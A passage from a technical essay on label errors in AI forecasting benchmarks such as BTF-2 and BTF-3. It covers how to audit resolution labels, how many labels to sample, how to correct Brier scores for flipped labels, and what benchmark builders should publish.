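No published test appears to show that questions that pass screening have fewer wrong labels than rejected ones. Bosse and colleagues hand-checked only questions that had passed, so their check can't show whether the 12,574 rejected questions would have produced more errors. Their questions were annulled less often than Metaculus's, but the two sets differ in many ways besides screening.

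The closest evidence suggests that filtering questions by their wording is of limited use against disputes. The best model that Wen and colleagues tested predicted Polymarket disputes from the rules with only 57% accuracy. Suppose a filter had that accuracy on both disputed and undisputed markets, and 0.4% of all markets led to disputes. The filter would discard 43% of the undisputed markets and lower the disputed share among those left only to 0.3%. A newer model might do better, but benchmark builders shouldn't assume that careful reading will remove most disputed questions.

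To test the screening directly, researchers could mix random samples of accepted and rejected questions and have people resolve them without knowing which had been accepted. They would need about 1,140 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 4%. At 13 minutes a question, resolving both groups would take nearly 500 hours.

Builders could make such a test easier by publishing the rejected questions and the reason for each rejection. They could also score the same AI systems on the rejected questions that have clear answers. If the ranking changed, readers would know that it depended on the filter, but not whether wrong labels or a different mix of questions caused the change.

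## Auditing labels and correcting scores

Even a carefully screened question can get the wrong label, so the only way to learn a benchmark's error rate is to check some of its labels. Bosse and colleagues checked 100 labels by hand, which produced an estimate of the error rate and a record of the mistakes AI resolvers make.

### How the AI resolvers did

Opus 4.5 served as the tiebreaker only on the 131 questions where the three Gemini 3 Pro agents disagreed. It agreed with the Gemini majority 74% of the time, so it overturned about 34 answers. The other 1,368 labels, on which the Gemini agents were unanimous, were not checked.

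The human checker found two flipped labels and two missed annulments. That is 4%, but the paper's estimate is 4.9%, because Bosse and colleagues started from a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the check. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct label:

(4 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 4.9%.

The interval of 1.6% to 9.8% comes from the same calculation. But the flip formula uses only the rate of flips. Two flips in 100 give an estimate of 2.9%, with an interval from about 0.6% to 7.0%.

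The resolvers annulled only five questions. Opus made all five annulments, and the Gemini agents alone would have made none. Opus saw only disputed questions, so an unanswerable question still got a label if the Gemini agents agreed on one. Bosse and colleagues attribute the lack of annulments to Gemini's tendency to trust search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Their prompt may also have contributed, because it told the agent to resolve the question "to YES or NO", accepted only true or false in the answer field, and left reasons for annulment to a separate field about weaknesses. Adding a third answer for annulment would be easy to test.

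The agents also struggled when the answer was in a searchable database. For example, the Gemini agents gave the wrong answer when asked whether OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list between 15 October and 31 December 2025. News outlets may not cover a few additions to a long list, so someone has to search the list itself. Most AI agents of the time couldn't reliably fill in forms, use search boxes, click to load data or extract figures from long PDFs, though newer agents may do better.

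Questions that require proof that an obscure event did not happen, such as the one about the Blue-Raman cable, are difficult to resolve even without a database. A resolver that answers no whenever it finds no evidence will err only by answering no when the event did happen.

The choice of model mattered too. For a question about whether the US transportation department would list certain road-safety grants on its website during a given period, Gemini looked at the current page, saw a "last updated" date within the period and checked no further. Depending on the prompt, Opus either recognised that it couldn't verify the answer or found copies of the page from the right dates in the Wayback Machine, a web archive.

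A model's accuracy in resolving questions can vary by topic. In an older experiment described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), researchers at Chainlink Labs had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, resolve 1,660 Polymarket markets. It was right on 89.3% of all the markets and 99.7% of those about sports results.

### Errors by the human checker

The 4.9% estimate assumes that the expert was always right. If the labels have a flip rate e, and the checker independently gives the wrong answer with probability h, the two will disagree on a share of questions equal to

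e(1 − h) + h(1 − e).

If 2% of labels are flipped and a checker is wrong 1% of the time, the checker's answer will differ from the label on 2.96% of questions, and about a third of those differences will be the checker's mistakes. The builder can estimate the checker's error rate, h, by having two people resolve the same questions separately. If each is wrong 1% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 2% of questions.

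Human checkers and the AI resolver may make related mistakes, however. Bosse and colleagues' timing figures are for manual resolution with AI assistance. A person who relies on an AI search tool can miss the same database entry as the AI resolver, and then the check won't catch the wrong label.

### An audit in six steps

1. Choose the standard of correctness. Under the ruling standard, the auditor compares the label with the platform's final decision, which takes seconds. Under the criteria standard, the auditor has to research the outcome.
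2. Draw a random sample from the full list of questions, including the ones that look obvious. Saving the random seed lets others confirm that nobody picked the questions by hand.
3. Hide the existing label, the resolver's explanation and all the forecasts. Bosse and colleagues told their agents to write a "bullet-proof" argument for each answer, and an auditor who read it first might find it hard to disagree.
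4. Answer the question again from the settling source, using the version of the data that the rules call for. The auditor needs the option to say that the question has no answer.
5. Give every mismatch to a second person, who sees both answers without knowing which is the label. This person should also recheck some of the matches, since the auditor and the label can be wrong together.
6. Record the answer, a link, a saved copy of the source, the passage that decides the question and the date of the check.

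### How many labels to check

To estimate a flip rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, an auditor of a large dataset needs

n = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 750 questions.

Checking this many questions would take about 163 hours at the 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues needed for manual resolution. A dataset of 1,499 questions needs a sample of only about 500, which would take 108 hours to check, because that sample covers a third of the labels and leaves fewer to estimate.

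An alternative is to check all 131 questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed, plus 200 random ones from the 1,368 on which they agreed. This takes about 72 hours. Suppose the auditor finds 16 flipped labels in the first group and 2 in the second. The two agreed-group errors represent 1% of that group, so the estimate for the whole dataset is

(16 + 1,368 × 0.01) / 1,499 = 2.0%.

| Plan for 1,499 questions with 2% of labels flipped | Hours | Margin of error | Flips found |
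| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 random questions | 22 | ±2.7 points | 2 |
| 331 random questions | 72 | ±1.3 points | 7 |
| 131 disputed and 200 agreed questions | 72 | ±1.2 points | 18 |
| 500 random questions | 108 | ±1.0 point | 10 |

In this example, targeting the disputed questions barely improves the estimate, but it finds many more errors to fix. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the agreed questions, which make up 91% of the dataset. Even if the auditor found no errors in the 200 agreed questions checked, as many as 1.5% of the agreed labels could be wrong, or about 20 labels.

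Choi and colleagues tested this kind of sampling on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when each group got the same number of checks, and 2.5 points when larger groups got more. An auditor who wants to estimate the overall rate should therefore be wary of using most of the checks on a small group of suspicious questions.

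Using an AI judge to check the labels looks cheaper. If the judge accepts a share s of correct labels and a share a of wrong ones, and accepts a share q overall, the share of correct labels is

(q − a) / (s − a).

Dividing by s − a magnifies uncertainty in the estimate. If a judge accepts 98% of correct labels (s) and 80% of wrong ones (a), the division multiplies the variance by 31. Measuring a also requires labels known to be wrong, which are rare. If 2% of labels are wrong, people would have to check about 2,500 random labels to find 50 wrong ones. In Choi and colleagues' MMLU-Pro tests, calibrating a judge needed fewer human labels than checking directly for only 6 of 56 pairs of models, and that comparison excludes the work of finding wrong answers for calibration.

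### Labels that models disagree with

Another shortcut is to check only the labels that contradict most models' answers. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) did this for eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. They flagged 1,140 questions, and an automated verifier with web search examined 998 of them. It confirmed 238 label errors (23.8%) and classified 653 flags as false alarms.

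The paper stresses that the 23.8% figure measures how often a flag was right, not the error rate of the benchmarks. Recorded answers that models reject are much more likely than average to be wrong. Dividing the 238 errors by all 48,662 questions would not give the error rate either, because that assumes every unflagged label is correct.

Both groups need checking. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* reports a more precise flagging method, in which 81% of flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged ones. If a method with those rates flagged 5% of a dataset, the overall share of bad items would be

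0.05 × 0.81 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 6.9%,

and about 40% of them would be among the unflagged items.

Flagging is harder in forecasting, because good forecasters often give a low probability to something that then happens, or a high one to something that doesn't. Wang and colleagues asked whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. The models they tested gave this a chance of 72% to 99%, but the film took $43.1 million. They also asked whether the US Mint would release a coin bearing Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September 2026. With access to both the news archive and the web, no model gave this more than 35%, but the mint released a $1 coin on an unannounced fast track. A flagging program would pick out both labels even though they are correct.

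A second problem is bias in the corrections. If a builder rechecks only the labels that disagree with a strong model's forecasts, they will find the errors that lowered the model's score but not those that raised it.

For example, suppose two models are equally accurate on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Ten labels are wrong, and on each of those questions one model gave the true answer a probability of 0.7 and the other gave it 0.3. Each model was right on five, so the wrong labels have no net effect on the gap between their scores. The builder then rechecks only the labels that disagree with the first model's forecasts, and corrects the five on which that model was right. Each correction moves the gap by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 in the first model's favour, for a total of 4.0. These corrections are accurate, but they make the first model appear to lead by an average of 0.004 per question.

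That is also the smallest difference that BTF-2 can detect, according to Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark from Bosse and colleagues' questions. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, they also report running an agent based on Opus 4.6 eight times on 200 questions that Gemini 3 Pro had found difficult. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. They suggest three possible reasons: missing information, a task beyond the agent's ability, or an outcome that really was unlikely. Another possible reason is that the question was labeled incorrectly.

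Those 89 questions would be a sensible place to look for wrong labels, but not the only one. Liptay and colleagues had experts review 130 of the Opus agent's worst forecasts. However, the experts were judging the agent's reasoning, which they found had significant errors in 24 cases.

A benchmark builder can reduce the bias by flagging a label for review when any of several models misses it, and by reviewing a random sample of the rest. Flagging only the labels that every model missed is fairer between the models, but it favours them all over human forecasters. It is safer to flag labels when resolvers disagree than to flag them based on forecasts, provided that no resolver uses the same model as a competitor.

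### Correcting the score

An audit can also be used to correct scores without finding every wrong label. If random flips occur at a known rate e, rearranging the flip formula gives an estimate of the true Brier score:

B = [observed score − (e/2)(1 + S)] / (1 − 2e).

The Opus 4.6 agent scored 0.131 on BTF-2. If its sharpness S were 0.5 and 2% of the labels were flipped, its corrected score would be (0.131 − 0.015) / 0.96 = 0.121.

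When errors run mostly in one direction, the correction has to treat yes and no labels differently. As before, m is the share of true yes outcomes recorded as no, and f the share of true no outcomes recorded as yes. The aim is to find a replacement score c₁ for questions labelled yes and c₀ for those labelled no, such that the average comes out right whatever the true answer:

(1 − m)c₁ + m c₀ = (1 − p)² if the event happened,

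f c₁ + (1 − f)c₀ = p² if it didn't.

Solving these two equations gives

c₁ = [(1 − f)(1 − p)² − m p²] / (1 − m − f),

c₀ = [(1 − m)p² − f(1 − p)²] / (1 − m − f).

In the earlier example, an even-handed forecaster ranked below a worse one who leaned towards no, because the benchmark had recorded a tenth of yes outcomes as no. Correcting the scores with m = 0.1 and f = 0 puts the even-handed forecaster ahead.

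| | Recorded score | Corrected score | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even-handed forecaster | 0.058 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Forecaster who leans no | 0.056 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

These are expected values, so a real benchmark would match them only approximately. Only the average score is meaningful. Scores for single questions can be better than perfect, as when a forecast of 0.8 on a question labelled yes gets −0.027.

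The correction also increases the variance. For random flips, dividing by 1 − 2e multiplies the standard error by 1.04 when e is 2% and by 1.25 when it is 10%. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) gives the company's forecasting system a lead of 0.010 over Claude Opus 4.8, with a margin of error of about 0.003. If the two systems were equally sharp and the metric were an ordinary Brier score with 10% of labels flipped, the correction would increase the lead to 0.0125 and the margin of error to 0.0038, so the lead would be no easier to distinguish from chance.

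Uncertainty about the flip rate usually matters more. Bosse and colleagues' 100 questions give an interval of 0.6% to 7.0% for that rate, so the Opus agent's corrected score could be anywhere from 0.128 to 0.091. That range is wider than the gap between the best and worst of the four agents in the original comparison. The gaps between agents change much less. If the Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro agents are equally sharp, their observed gap of 0.012 is still 0.012 after correction at the low end of the interval and rises to 0.014 at the high end.

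The method fails when the chance of an error depends on the question. Suppose half a benchmark is about sport and has no wrong labels, and the other half is about policy and has 4% of its labels flipped. One calibrated forecaster is sharp on sport (S = 0.9) and cautious on policy (S = 0.1), and a second has the reverse pattern. Both have a true Brier score of 0.125.

| | Recorded | Corrected with the 2% average |
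| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp on sport | 0.127 | 0.117 |
| Sharp on policy | 0.143 | 0.133 |

Using the average rate leaves a false gap of 0.017, slightly larger than the one in the recorded scores. Correcting each topic with its own rate would fix this example but would require auditing each topic separately. No correction of this kind works if the resolver tends to make the same mistakes as one of the forecasters.

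### Relabel, drop or report a range

An auditor who finds a wrong label is right to change it when the source that settles the question is clear. But correcting the errors in a random sample of 100 labels does little for a dataset of 1,499, because the other 1,399 probably contain about 14 times as many errors.

The number of labels to change also depends on how much agreement between judges the builder requires. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors in the test set, but at least two of three AI judges agreed on only 118, and all three on 38. A builder could relabel the cases with full agreement and mark the rest as uncertain. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes HLE-Verified, a checked version of the exam benchmark Humanity's Last Exam,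 as separating items into verified, revised and uncertain.

Some mislabelled questions have no correct answer to replace the wrong one. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) proposes labelling unanswerable medical calculations "N/A" and rewarding models that decline to answer them. That suits a test of whether a model declines when it should, but a probability of yes can't express "N/A", so a forecasting benchmark would normally annul the question.

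Dropping doubtful questions is quicker than researching them. Liptay and colleagues cut the 1,499 questions to 1,417 for BTF-2, removing any with ambiguous criteria, a risk of incorrect resolution, or an outcome that people could have known beforehand. This probably removed some wrong labels, but it seems to have mostly removed easy questions. Gemini 3 Pro's original forecasts scored 0.134 on the full set and 0.138 on the remaining questions, which implies a better score of roughly 0.065 on the 82 that were dropped. If many of those had been mislabelled at random, its score on them should have been poor. Either the answers were easy to work out, or Gemini made the same mistakes when forecasting that it had made when resolving the questions.

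The remaining option is to keep the labels and report how much the result could change. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a study of why AI agents take wrong actions in simulated environments, uses this approach. The researchers found 398 affected records in one environment, kept the original labels and repeated the analysis without those records. For one system, the share of errors made after correctly reading the situation rose from 66% to 71%, so the published figure was, if anything, too low.

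A range can also account for errors that nobody has found. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of how benchmark design has changed since 2024, reports that four of its larger trends would hold even if up to 5% of the labels in each year were wrong, while some smaller ones could reverse. The paper adds that this doesn't show the real error rate is below 5%.

The same test is easy to apply to a forecasting leaderboard. For each question on which the leader was closer than the runner-up to the recorded answer, flipping the label would reduce the leader's total advantage by twice the difference between their forecasts. Adding these reductions, largest first, until they exceed that advantage gives the smallest number of wrong labels that could put the runner-up ahead.

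FutureSearch reports a Brier score of 0.112 for its own system and 0.116 for Claude Opus 5 on the binary questions of BTF-3, the successor to BTF-2. Over 2,015 questions, the difference is about 8 points of total squared error. Fourteen wrong labels (0.7%) would account for it if they all favoured FutureSearch's system and the two forecasts differed by 0.3 on each mislabelled question. Under the same assumptions, it would take nearly 120 wrong labels to account for the system's lead over GLM-5.3, which scored 0.147.

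Reporting this number alongside an audited error rate is usually better than publishing a corrected score, because the correction assumes that errors are random. Clear mistakes are still worth relabelling, as long as the search for them didn't depend on which forecasters had missed the question.

### What a benchmark should publish

Readers need the evidence for each label. FutureSearch includes a written explanation with citations for each resolution in its BTF-2 dataset, so outsiders can audit the labels. Saved copies of the cited sources would also help, since an AI can misread a source when it writes an explanation.

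A benchmark's answer counts should add up to its number of questions. FutureSearch's announcement gives 385 yes and 1,027 no answers, a total of 1,412, but the dataset has 1,417 questions. The stated yes rate of 27.3% also matches a total of 1,412. The announcement says that 1,412 rows have a substantial research summary, so the other five may be incomplete. A table of yes, no, annulled, unresolved and removed questions, with the reason for each removal, would explain the difference.

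Each set of labels needs a version number. Epoch AI describes BTF-3 as having 1,515 binary and 392 numeric questions, while FutureSearch's leaderboard now lists 2,015 and 371. A score "on BTF-3" could therefore refer to at least two different sets of questions. A change log should list every question added, removed or relabelled, with the old label, the new one, the date and the reason.

Versions matter even more when other researchers reuse the questions. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reported that its system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Karger and colleagues designed that benchmark's dataset labels to follow the latest available data. Anyone comparing a newer system with the *AIA Forecaster* result should therefore use the labels from the original evaluation or rescore both systems on the current ones. Rescoring is possible only if the researchers keep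 the individual forecasts as well as the average scores.

Builders should publish their audits in enough detail for others to recalculate the error rate. They should report how they chose the sample, how many labels they checked, how many were wrong in each direction, how many questions should have been annulled, and how often the auditors disagreed. FutureSearch's BTF-3 page describes several checks for leaked outcomes but no audit of the labels. The company says running a frontier model on about 1,900 questions costs around $2,000. Paying someone $50 an hour to check 500 labels would cost about $5,400, less than three such runs.
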